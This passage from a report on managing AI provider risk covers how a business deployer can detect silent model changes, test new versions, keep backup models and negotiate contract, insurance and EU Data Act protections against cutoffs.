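Log-probability tracking works only if an API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Anthropic is not among the companies in the table, so the results do not cover Claude.

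Even on a suitable API, the method examines only the first token of a reply to a meaningless prompt. It could miss a change that shortens answers but leaves their openings the same. It would also probably miss a new safety classifier that blocks questions about malware, because the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger it. A routing fault that affects one request in a hundred would barely change the average.

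Providers can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raised the cost of each check there. It did not add this requirement to its own API. A provider could also hide a change by recognizing the test prompt and returning stored values, but it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

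An alert also does not show what caused the change or whether the answers got better or worse. The same shift in probabilities might come from new weights, a new system prompt or a different type of chip. The claims firm would still have to run its own tests to learn whether the model now misreads the excess.

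## Technical safeguards: testing, version control and backup models

The claims firm can build tests from its own work to decide whether a changed model is good enough. Tests cannot restore access after a cutoff, so the firm may also need a backup model.

### Testing a new version before adopting it

The firm's vendor, or the firm itself if it buys directly from a provider, first pins a model snapshot so that it can choose when to adopt an announced upgrade. It then builds a fixed test set, for example 500 closed claims whose correct outcomes staff have confirmed. When a new version appears, it runs both versions on the same claims and keeps the old one if the new one misses a threshold. It should save the old version's answers, because it cannot produce new ones once the provider retires the snapshot.

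The tests also need to run when nobody has announced a change. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide by employees of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends running them daily and looking more closely at any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. It also recommends including cases that an earlier prompt change fixed, since the fix may not work on a different model.

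They also advise changing one thing at a time. Suppose the vendor adopts a new model and rewrites its prompt on the same day, and accuracy falls from 96% to 93%. The vendor can't tell which change caused the drop, but it could have if it had first tested the new model with the old prompt.

Chishti and colleagues organize this routine into a framework with three components:

- A production contract lists the behaviour that the deployer requires, with a measurable threshold for each item. It is an internal document, not an agreement with the provider.
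- A risk-category-based regression suite groups the test prompts by the kind of failure they are meant to catch and scores each group separately.
- A compatibility gate compares each group's score with the contract and blocks the new version, pending review, if any group falls short.

Their example is an assistant that writes database software. More than 95% of its code must pass the tests, all of its JSON (a structured text format that other programs read) must be valid, and none of its code may contain a security violation. Separate scores matter because a new model can improve on average and still get worse at one task. At the claims firm, an average score could rise because the letters were better written, even if they contained more mistakes about the excess.

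The evidence for the framework is thin. Its small trial of seven Claude models covered login code, data validation and structured output, with three to five runs of each prompt. Login and database functions were fairly stable across models, but the results of JSON tasks varied more. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns. An overall score could have hidden that difference. The trial compared models already known to be different, using Claude's website, and didn't test a gate on a live service, so it doesn't show how many bad updates a gate would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

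Chishti and colleagues also set their thresholds by intuition, which is risky with a small test set. A model with a true success rate of 96% has a 37% chance of missing the "more than 95%" threshold on a 100-case test. If a model makes no serious errors in 500 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.6%, or about five claims a day at the firm.

A test gate works only on changes that the deployer can refuse. If the provider alters the system around a pinned snapshot, the new behaviour is already live when the test fails. The deployer can then adapt its prompt, give the work to staff or switch to a backup model.

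### Measuring how much changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of AI systems, define a simple measure of drift. It is the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

where x is a request drawn from the deployer's normal work, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for it. For the claims firm, the possible outcomes might be to approve a claim, reject it or refer it to an adjuster.

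If 20 of the 500 test claims get a different outcome, D is 4%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so the true figure is probably between 2.3% and 5.7%. At 800 claims a day, a D of 4% means about 32 different outcomes every day.

Someone still has to read the 20 claims and judge whether each change is an improvement. Suppose the new version corrected 14 mistakes and introduced 6. Accuracy would rise by 1.6 points, but the new version would mishandle about ten claims a day that the old one handled correctly. If the six new mistakes are needless referrals, each takes an adjuster a few minutes, but if they are wrongful rejections, the firm should probably keep the old version.

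D does not detect changes that leave the outcome the same. If a new model approves the same claims as before but misreads the excess on every one, D is zero, which is why Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. D can also include chance variation, which the firm can estimate by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 10 of the 500 claims, much of the apparent drift may be noise.

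### Backups against four events

A deployer can arrange a backup with a second provider, buy the same model through another host, or run an open-weight model in-house.

| Event | Second provider | Same model, another host | Open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Works unless the order covers that provider too | Fails if the order names the model | Keeps running, though a government could forbid its use |
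| Provider's termination | Works unless the second provider objects for the same reason | Works only if the provider's ban does not extend to the host | Works |
| Retirement | Works, after testing | Often gains weeks or months | Works for as long as the deployer maintains it |
| Outage | Works if the two failures are independent | Works if the fault is in the first host's own systems | Works if the deployer's own machines do |

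A second host did not help against the June 2026 order because Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 from AWS. A second American provider could face an order of its own.

Downloaded weights would keep working, but the law could change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

When a provider cuts off a customer, whether the customer can still get the model through another host depends on the reason for the cutoff. Windsurf found some Claude capacity elsewhere, but Anthropic's ownership rule applies to Chinese-owned customers on every cloud. When a model is retired, another host usually keeps it available for longer, though Bedrock's end date for Opus 4 came before Anthropic's.

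### How good the open-weight option is

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on how long open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

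The lag depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

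Even a ten-month lag may not matter to a deployer doing routine work. A firm that pinned a closed model a year ago is already behind the frontier, and a current open-weight model may score higher than the one it would replace. Using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Drafting a claims assessment takes much less. But these scores and estimates are averages over other people's tasks, so the firm's 500 claims are a better guide to how well a model will do its work.

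Open-weight models cost less than closed ones when used through a host. Mozilla found the best one three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Running such a model in-house can be expensive. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, most of the memory of eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, keeping eight chips ready all year costs about $280,000.

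A smaller model is more realistic for most firms. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Renting an open-weight model from a host is another compromise. If one host refuses the customer, another can supply the same weights. The customer should test each host separately, because hosts can run the same weights differently.

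### Why prompts and tools do not transfer cleanly

A vendor usually writes its prompt by trial and error on one model. If that model tends to promise payment, the vendor adds "Never promise payment", and perhaps repeats it in capital letters until the model complies. Another model may take the same instruction so literally that it refuses to mention payment at all. Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend retesting every prompt, even unchanged ones, when a deployer adds a fallback model.

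One request can involve several prompts. In one example, separate prompts check a question for safety, classify it, rewrite it for a search, generate an answer and format the result. A vendor with five such prompts and two models has ten prompt-model combinations to maintain.

Tools cause further problems because a model must format its requests exactly as the software expects, for example when looking up a policy, and providers' formats differ. Many deployers use a gateway, a program that translates requests and passes them to several providers, but the translation can fail. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug that merged the details of separate tool requests into one unreadable block, although the model had answered correctly.

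The retesting recurs because providers eventually retire both models. In the earlier example, an organization with 40 workflows spent about 69 person-days a year on migration when each model lasted 14 months. Keeping a second hosted model equally well tested would raise that to about 137.

Falling back to an older model from the same provider is cheaper. Gartner's *First Take* (2026), the research firm's response to the June order, argues without giving data that this is rarely enough for critical work. Forrester's judgment that the suspension did little harm suggests otherwise, at least for customers who had used Fable 5 for only three days. An older model is a reasonable backup if the new one fails or disappears, but it is useless if the provider closes the account.

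### The availability calculation

A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports similar uptime over 90 days, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, though a provider's API can be more or less reliable than its chatbot.

If two such providers fail independently, both are down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, which is only 13 minutes a year. But some failures might hit both at once, for example because both rent computers in the same data centre. In general,

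hours without service ≈ 8,760 × (u₁ × u₂ + c)

where u₁ and u₂ are the shares of time that each provider is down for its own reasons, and c is the share of time that a common cause takes both down. If c is just 0.1%, it adds almost nine hours.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers, perfect failover | 13 minutes |
| Two independent providers, failover that fails one time in ten | 4.6 hours |
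| Two providers with a shared failure 0.1% of the time, perfect failover | 9 hours |

Adding a third provider to the last arrangement would save at most 13 minutes if the common cause also affected that provider. A deployer would gain more by finding out what its two providers share.

The calculation covers only outages. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 432 hours, about ten times the yearly downtime of a service with 99.5% uptime, and nobody could have predicted it from an uptime percentage.

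### The outages of September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) noted that such failures are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

Claude's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's at 6:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from 7:43 to 8:17. Claude had recovered by 9:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. All three therefore had problems at once for 34 minutes.

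Nobody has established a common cause. SpaceX's AI division, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming an outside supplier. According to IDC, Anthropic gets computing capacity from SpaceX, so the Memphis outage could explain both the Grok and Anthropic failures, which began seven minutes apart. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate problem. Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents, according to CircleID.

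A rough calculation also suggests that the outages were linked. Three independent services with 99.5% availability would all be down together for about four seconds a year, so we would expect a 34-minute overlap about once every 500 years. If Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause and ChatGPT failed separately, we would expect one every two or three years. Coincidence is likelier than these figures suggest, because the failures were partial and outages probably cluster in busy hours. Still, a deployer that used Grok as its backup for Claude should not assume that the two fail independently.

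Google's Gemini is a less certain case. Users reported problems, but Google announced none. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* cites outside monitoring that showed a shorter period of failures in Gemini's API.

Ticong (2026) concludes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little when several services fail together. That was true for people moving from one chatbot to another, but it is less clear for businesses, because neither Xinhua nor CircleID lists OpenAI's API among the affected services. Software that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's may have kept working.

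### Backups that nobody has exercised

A backup can fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired credential, an unpaid bill or a model that the provider has since retired. Providers also limit how many requests an account can send per minute, and an account that has been idle for a year may have too low a limit to handle all the traffic when the deployer switches to it.

While testing failover for *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) switched 100 conversations at once to a free Gemini account that allowed 15 requests a minute. The system retried each rejected request after exactly two seconds, so the requests kept arriving together, the account never recovered and the whole system crashed. The remedy is to wait about twice as long after each failure, plus a random fraction of a second, so that the requests spread out.

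Their main experiment tested whether a backup model could continue a conversation after the primary model failed. Each of 150 artificial conversations began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, and ended with a question about it. The primary model, from OpenAI, failed when the question arrived, and a Claude model answered instead. Over five runs, Claude answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last question.

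The zero follows from the test's design, since Claude could not report a fact that nobody had sent it. Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway company, present this as how existing gateways behave, but they also describe the gateway LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request, which normally contains the whole conversation. The risk of losing the conversation is greater when it is stored only on the failed provider's servers, as with threads in OpenAI's old Assistants API.

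An early version of their own test software mixed up conversations when 100 ran at once, and the success rate fell to about 28%. In a claims system, the same mistake could put one homeowner's details into another's letter. The software had worked almost perfectly with five conversations, so a quick trial would not have revealed the problem. Ordinary monitoring might miss it too, because every request still receives a normal-looking reply.

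Badagi and colleagues recommend a separate test for each recovery path. The claims firm could also send 2% of its live claims, or 16 a day, to the backup all year. It would then discover an expired credential within a day. Once or twice a year it should send a full morning's work to the backup, because 16 claims a day are too few to test the account's limits.

### When to accept the risk

Abbas and colleagues calculate the cost of a request by adding the expected damage from failures to the running costs. The same reasoning applies to a backup, which is worth buying if

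yearly cost of the backup < yearly chance of a cutoff × loss that the backup would prevent

Suppose the claims firm estimates a 10% chance each year of a cutoff that creates its backlog of 24,000 claims, and each delayed claim costs $5. The expected loss is $12,000 a year. If keeping a second provider ready takes 15 person-days at $500 each, the backup costs $7,500 plus usage fees and is probably worth it.

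By contrast, a three-person travel agency that uses a model to draft emails might lose only 20 hours to extra typing during a cutoff. At $30 an hour, that is $600, so a 10% annual chance of a cutoff makes the expected loss $60 a year. Even two days of testing would cost far more, so the agency should accept the risk and write its own emails until service returns. All these figures are invented, but the two cases differ so much that even large errors in the figures wouldn't change the conclusions.

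A small organization can reasonably go without a backup model if its staff can do the work by hand for as long as a switch would take and a delay would not seriously hurt anyone. A low share of traffic, like the 5% that Cursor reported, does not by itself justify going without a backup, because 5% of a clinic's requests might include every check for dangerous drug combinations.

Abbas and colleagues exclude such harms from the sum and instead set a maximum acceptable probability for them. They also count damage to everyone affected, not just to the operator. The claims firm's $5 may cover its overtime, but it doesn't include the harm to a homeowner who waits six weeks in a damp kitchen.

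An organization that accepts the risk should still keep its own copies of its prompts, documents and past conversations, so that a cutoff does not leave it without access to them, as happened with Nayara's email.

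## Contracts: what standard terms allow and what customers can negotiate

A backup model limits the damage after a provider cuts off a customer. A contract could also help by requiring the provider to give warning, keep the service running for a while, or pay for the loss. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud provide little of this protection. Some large buyers negotiate better terms, but small deployers usually accept the standard ones when they open an account.

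### What the standard terms allow

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes in companies' terms. The table's OpenAI entries on notice of suspension, termination and uptime come from an earlier version, dated May 31, 2025. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated June 17, 2025, and Google last changed its cloud terms on September 2, 2026.

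| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | January 1, 2026 | June 17, 2025 | September 2, 2026 |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, breach of the agreement or policies, preventing harm | Legal bar, breach, risk to the service, much higher costs, cutoff by one of Anthropic's suppliers | Include late payment, risk of non-payment, AI abuse and threats to the service |
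| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to warn first, but none if necessary | Reasonable efforts, with no set period | Can take effect as soon as Google gives notice |
| Ending the contract | For insolvency or a breach not fixed in 30 days; otherwise at the end of the term | Without cause, on 30 days' notice | For a breach not fixed in 30 days, or at once if Google judges that the customer's breach cannot be fixed |
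| Changing the service | Allowed, but the customer may leave after a material reduction | No limit in the main terms | 12 months' notice of API changes that break existing software |
| Uptime commitment | None in the main agreement | None | Credits under separate uptime agreements |
| Refunds | Only where the law or the agreement provides for them | No general right in the main terms | "No Refunds" clause added in October 2025 |
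| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for a suspension | Capped |

Anthropic's terms give it the most freedom to end a contract, since it needs no reason to do so. It can also suspend a customer if a supplier has cut off something Anthropic needs to serve that customer. A deployer could therefore lose its model over a dispute between two companies it has no contract with.

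OpenAI can end a contract before the agreed term is over only if the customer breaches it or becomes insolvent, but it can suspend a customer more easily. Under its *Business terms* of November 2023, OpenAI could suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. The 2025 version drops that promise and allows suspension for any violation.

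If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. Suppose the claims firm buys directly from OpenAI and receives such a notice. Five days may be too short to test the changed service properly. If the firm leaves, it has about 26 working days of service left, but switching takes 30 working days. It may also owe any unpaid minimum commitment, which under the 2025 text falls due when the contract ends unless the customer terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving over a reduced service qualifies.

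The liability caps are low compared with the losses. At an assumed price of 10 cents per claim, the firm pays about $20,000 a year for 200,000 claims. A backlog of 24,000 claims at $5 each costs it $120,000, six times the $20,000 cap. The firm might not recover even $20,000, because both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude liability for lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute.

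Uptime credits are even smaller. An older Google Cloud uptime agreement, not specific to AI, limits them to half of one month's bill. For the claims firm, that limit would be about $830, while a day without the model costs it $4,000. The customer must send log files to prove the failure, and Google settles disputes using its own records.

A customer that wants its service restored may also have to wait for a hearing. OpenAI's 2025 terms require up to 60 days of informal talks before arbitration. The terms let either side ask a court to stop misuse of the service but do not mention court orders to restore it. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of talks but leave both sides free to seek a court order.

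### The hold-up problem

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the hold-up problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A buyer can choose among several suppliers before it signs a contract. Once it has invested in equipment or knowledge that suits only one of them, that supplier can demand more, up to what it would cost the buyer to leave. Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) uses the term "fundamental transformation" for this shift from many possible partners to one.

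For a deployer, the investment consists of prompts, tests and connecting software. Suppose the claims firm pays $20,000 a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Moving to the rival would cost $30,000. If the firm would use the rival's model for three years, its current provider can charge up to $10,000 a year more before leaving becomes worthwhile. Ignoring interest,

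largest yearly price rise = switching cost ÷ years the replacement would last

When a provider retires a model, its bargaining position weakens temporarily because the customer must retest its work whether it stays or switches. If moving to the provider's next model costs $20,000 and moving to a rival's costs $30,000, switching adds only $10,000. The months before a planned migration are therefore a good time to negotiate.

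A long contract with a fixed price would help, but it can't cover everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that the owner of an asset controls whatever the contract leaves open. The provider owns the model, so if the contract sets the price and uptime but omits safety classifiers, the provider can add one that blocks a tenth of the customer's requests.

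The theory fits the AI cases only partly. Providers mostly sell to small customers from a public price list, so a provider that raised prices to exploit existing customers would also put off new ones. OpenAI's 2025 terms allow it to change list prices on 14 days' notice, and Anthropic's allow it on 30. But in the 2025 and 2026 cutoff cases, providers stopped service or threatened to, and none is known to have asked for more money first, even from Windsurf, which said it was willing to pay. Losing service therefore seems a greater danger for deployers than a price increase.

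### Clauses that would help

Six clauses would address most of the gaps in the standard terms. The last column is a judgment about bargaining power, since negotiated AI contracts are rarely public.

| Clause | Main cost to the provider | Who could probably get it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum life for a pinned version | Chips reserved for an old model | Customers that pay for reserved capacity |
| Notice of behaviour changes | Slower releases and some staff time | Large customers, whose notices could then go to everyone |
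| Reasons and an appeal before suspension | Staff time, and the risk that abuse continues | Governments and large companies |
| Transition period after termination | Serving a customer it no longer wants | Large vendors |
| Limits on change-of-control exits | Possibly supplying a competitor | Very few customers |
| Help with migration | Little for exporting data, more for engineers' time | Most businesses for the data, large ones for the engineers |

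**Minimum life.** The provider would promise to keep a named snapshot running, unchanged, for perhaps 18 months. Eight chips cost $280,000 a year by the earlier estimate, which is far too much to spend on one customer that pays $20,000 but only $280 each if 1,000 customers share the model. Some of Google's master agreements already make a similar promise about whole services, with 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service and 36 months for a "Key Service", according to Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts*. The promise lapses if Google offers something "materially similar", which a newer model might well be, so a customer should name the snapshot in the clause. Google Cloud's deprecation policy also excludes anything not yet generally available, such as a preview model.

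**Notice of behaviour changes.** A provider could give 30 days' notice of planned changes to weights, system prompts or default settings, and report urgent safety changes within a day of making them. Announcing a new classifier weeks ahead would also warn the people it is meant to stop. Sending a notice written for one customer to thousands more takes little extra work, so small deployers could benefit from the terms a large one negotiates.

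Customers can ask for a clause that gives them reasons and an appeal when the provider suspends access. Except in emergencies, the provider would name the policy, describe the conduct in general terms and allow, say, five working days for a reply. OpenAI's 2023 promise went some way towards this, so the request isn't unrealistic. Where possible, the clause should also limit a suspension to the user whose conduct prompted it.

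A **transition period** clause would require the provider to continue the service at the same price for 60 days after a termination, unless the law forbids it or the customer is causing serious harm. The claims firm needs 30 working days, or six weeks, to switch, so it would avoid the backlog of 24,000 claims. The provider would mainly object that a customer it suspects of distillation could collect answers for another two months. Limits on daily use would reduce that risk.

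**Change of control.** A customer could ask that a change of control let the provider end the contract only if the new owner is a named competitor or under sanctions, and only with six months' notice. That much notice may be hard to get, since even Cursor, one of OpenAI's largest customers, had a contract that allowed no more than 76 days. The clause also would not protect the customer if the provider could still end any contract on 30 days' notice, as Anthropic's standard terms allow, so the customer would have to negotiate both.

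Customers can ask for **help with migration**, which would require the provider to export prompts, settings and past conversations, and to let the customer run the old and new models side by side. The customer would need the export promptly because OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination. A cheap way to leave is to train a small open-weight model on the answers the firm has already received, but this is legally risky because the providers' bans on building competing products might cover it. OpenAI exempts models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as the customer does not distribute them. A firm that wants to train a replacement for its own use should ask for an explicit exemption.

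### What a strong buyer obtained

A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on April 30, 2026, shows how far the standard terms can move. In it, OpenAI accepts several limits that ordinary customers do not get:

- It may suspend the whole service only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency. An addendum sends any suspension for a breach through the government's dispute procedure.
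- It must keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending.
- It needs the government's consent before materially reducing the service or transferring the contract to another company.
- It refunds prepaid fees for a service that it discontinues.

OpenAI made these concessions at least partly because it had to change its standard agreement to sell to the government. According to the addendum, parts of that agreement conflict with procurement law. The government version still caps liability at 12 months' fees, excludes lost profits, and sets no minimum life for a model. A medium-sized company will struggle to improve on terms that the US government accepted.

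A smaller customer can still choose to sign an order form instead of buying through a web page. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, later changes to the agreement generally do not affect an order form that both sides have signed, but they do apply to customers who bought through a web page. The order form also takes precedence over the other contract documents, so it is the best place for a negotiated clause. The form should state that it prevails over the service terms as well, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, state that they override a customer's agreement if the two conflict.

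A customer with little bargaining power can also avoid large prepayments. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* let the company suspend or terminate a prepaid balance, and a customer that tries to transfer credits can lose them without a refund.

### A government order

None of the six clauses would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. A contract cannot authorize what the government forbids, and Anthropic's terms let it suspend service immediately if it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits the service. OpenAI's terms list government action among the events for which neither side is liable.

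A contract can still determine who bears some of the cost. It could stop the customer's minimum payments during the suspension, require the provider to refund unused credit, and let the customer leave if service has not returned after ten days. It should also release the customer from any promise to buy only from this provider.

A contract could also require the provider to apply an order no more widely than necessary. In June, a company with only American staff might have used such a clause to demand that Anthropic restore its access. But the clause would have helped only if the two companies had already agreed on a way to check the staff's nationality. Building such a check for a single customer would be expensive, and the provider would still risk penalties if it failed.

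### A vendor that loses its account

If a provider terminates the claims vendor's account, the claims firm has no contract with the provider to rely on, and OpenAI's terms give third parties no rights. A transition period in the vendor's contract with the provider would help the firm, but only the vendor could enforce it, and a vendor in a dispute with its provider may have other priorities.

The firm's main protection is its contract with the vendor, which could require the vendor to name the model's provider, pass on any notice from that provider within one working day, and keep a second model ready that has been tested on the firm's claims. The vendor would probably charge for the second model, though it can spread the cost over all its clients. The firm has more bargaining power with the vendor than it would with OpenAI, because it may be one of the vendor's larger customers.

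Compensation is less dependable. If 50 clients each lose $120,000, the vendor owes $6 million in the same month that its product stops working, and it may go bankrupt instead of paying.

A step-in right would let the firm take over the vendor's access to the model and pay the provider directly. The provider would have to agree in advance, since OpenAI forbids customers to transfer API keys. A provider that has banned a vendor would have little reason to refuse a client that followed the rules, if it can tell the two apart. Separate credentials for each of the vendor's clients would make that easier.

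### A silent update

If a model gets worse without notice, the customer first has to find a contractual promise that the provider has broken. Anthropic supplies its service "as is". OpenAI's 2025 agreement warrants that the service will materially match its documentation, but OpenAI writes that documentation, and instructions for using a model are unlikely to set an acceptable error rate for a task such as reading the excess on an insurance claim.

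The customer then has to show that the model has become worse. Suppose the firm finds 10 errors in a sample of 500 claims in May and 20 in a different sample of 500 in June. The error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The provider could also argue that the June claims were harder, and only the provider has the records of what it changed.

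A performance clause lets the firm leave without having to show why the model got worse. The two sides agree on 500 test claims, the exact settings and a minimum score. If the model scores below the minimum in two consecutive runs, the firm may leave without paying the rest of its commitment. Every run uses the same claims, so the provider can't attribute a lower score to harder claims.

Providers would object that they cannot guarantee results on every customer's private test, and that a customer could design a test for the model to fail. They might accept a right to leave more readily than a duty to pay damages, because they would lose only future sales. The clause would let the firm stop paying for the model sooner, but it would not help the 320 homeowners whose excess the firm has already got wrong.

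### Escrow of model weights

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its program with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Weight escrow would apply the same arrangement to an AI model's weights. The deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model and probably its safety classifiers, since the weights alone would not reproduce the service.

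Most customers could not run a model released to them. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the chips alone would cost more than twice as much per year as the claims firm's entire loss from a 24,000-claim backlog. Customers could share the cost by naming a host to run the model for all of them, but the host would need to have the chips available at the time of the release.

Security is an even larger obstacle. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model permanently, so the agent would need security as strong as the provider's. After a release, the provider could no longer block dangerous requests or ban abusive users. The provider also has good reason to refuse because it would be giving up its main commercial asset.

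Escrow would be most useful after a provider goes bankrupt or retires a model early. It would not help a customer whom the provider accuses of misuse, because no provider would agree to hand its weights to that customer. During the June 2026 suspension, giving a foreign customer the weights would have been much more clearly an export than letting the customer use the model remotely.

Escrow companies advertise escrow for AI systems, and it can make sense for a small vendor that has trained its own modest model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not offer it, and neither company has announced that it has placed its leading models in escrow for customers. OpenAI's service terms require a customer whose licence ends to delete even the software that OpenAI let it install on its own machines.

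### Insurance for lost business

Many cyber insurance policies cover income lost when a supplier's computer systems fail, usually after a waiting period of several hours. These policies could cover a long outage at an AI provider, but they typically require an attack or a technical failure, so they typically don't cover a cutoff made to enforce the provider's terms or obey an export order. Many policies also exclude losses caused by government action.

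Some insurers sell policies for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. These products mainly cover poor performance by AI systems, so they come closer to covering a silent update than a cutoff. Insurance against a provider deliberately withdrawing does not appear to be a standard product.

One reason may be that a single decision can affect every policyholder at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 10% yearly chance of losing $120,000, and each pays a yearly premium of $15,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer collects $15 million a year and pays out about $12 million. If all the firms use the same model and lose it together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but $120 million, or eight years' premiums, in the year the loss occurs. It would have to hold a large reserve,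 charge much more or limit how many customers of one provider it insures.

A deployer that already has cyber insurance can ask its insurer whether the policy counts the AI provider as a covered supplier if the deployer uses it only through a vendor, and whether the policy pays out if the provider stops the service on purpose. The claims firm's expected loss is $12,000 a year, so a $15,000 policy that excludes deliberate cutoffs is a worse purchase than keeping a second provider ready for $7,500 plus usage fees.

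## Law and regulation: who is protected when a provider leaves

A law that binds every provider could give small deployers better terms than they can negotiate themselves. The EU has such a law for customers who want to change cloud suppliers, and financial regulators in the EU and the UK require banks and insurers to plan for losing a supplier. Most of these rules do much less for a customer whose provider cuts it off.

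### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The switching rules in the EU's Data Act have applied since September 12, 2025. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a cloud contract must let the customer start a switch after no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 calendar days to complete the move, and must keep the service running and help with the transfer. From January 12, 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch.

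A supplier that can show 30 days is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. The two months' notice only starts the switching process. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that the German version of the Act misleadingly called this notice a notice of termination, although the contract continues until the switch is complete or the transition period expires.

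If the claims firm is based in the EU, buys directly from a provider, and gives notice on June 1, it can keep the old service until about August 31. It needs only until mid-July to switch.

The Act does little to reduce the firm's largest cost, retesting. The provider has to hand over the firm's inputs and outputs, but not its own trade secrets, and only providers of basic infrastructure such as servers have to help the customer get equivalent results elsewhere. A provider may also charge a proportionate penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early. A customer that uses two providers side by side may still have to pay for moving data between them, but only at cost.

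### Is a model API covered?

The switching rules cover a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API probably qualifies if businesses pay for it by usage, because they are effectively buying computing. The case is stronger for Bedrock and Azure OpenAI because they belong to larger clouds.

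The opposing argument starts from an example in the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026). As Gauci summarizes it, a music streaming service falls outside the definition because its customers pay for music, not for computing resources they can configure. A provider could argue that its API customers likewise pay for answers and do not control the chips. Gauci thinks this argument works for ordinary chatbots but not for business APIs.

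Gauci's reading seems better, because an API customer can raise or lower its usage at will, much as it would with rented servers. But the Commission says in its document that its views are not authoritative, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. According to The Next Web, nobody had ruled on the question as of late August 2026.

Even if the Act covers APIs, it exempts versions that a supplier offers only for testing and for a limited time. This might exclude some preview models, such as the Gemini preview that Google redirected in 2025. The Act defines a customer as someone who has a contract with the supplier, so the claims firm in the original example, which buys its software from a vendor, would have rights against the vendor but not the model's provider.

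### The provider that leaves first

The Act defines switching as something the customer does, and its preamble calls it "a customer-driven operation". The switching chapter does not limit when a provider may end a contract. A customer that chooses to leave Anthropic could therefore have about three months of continued service, while one whose contract Anthropic ends without cause gets 30 days under the standard terms.

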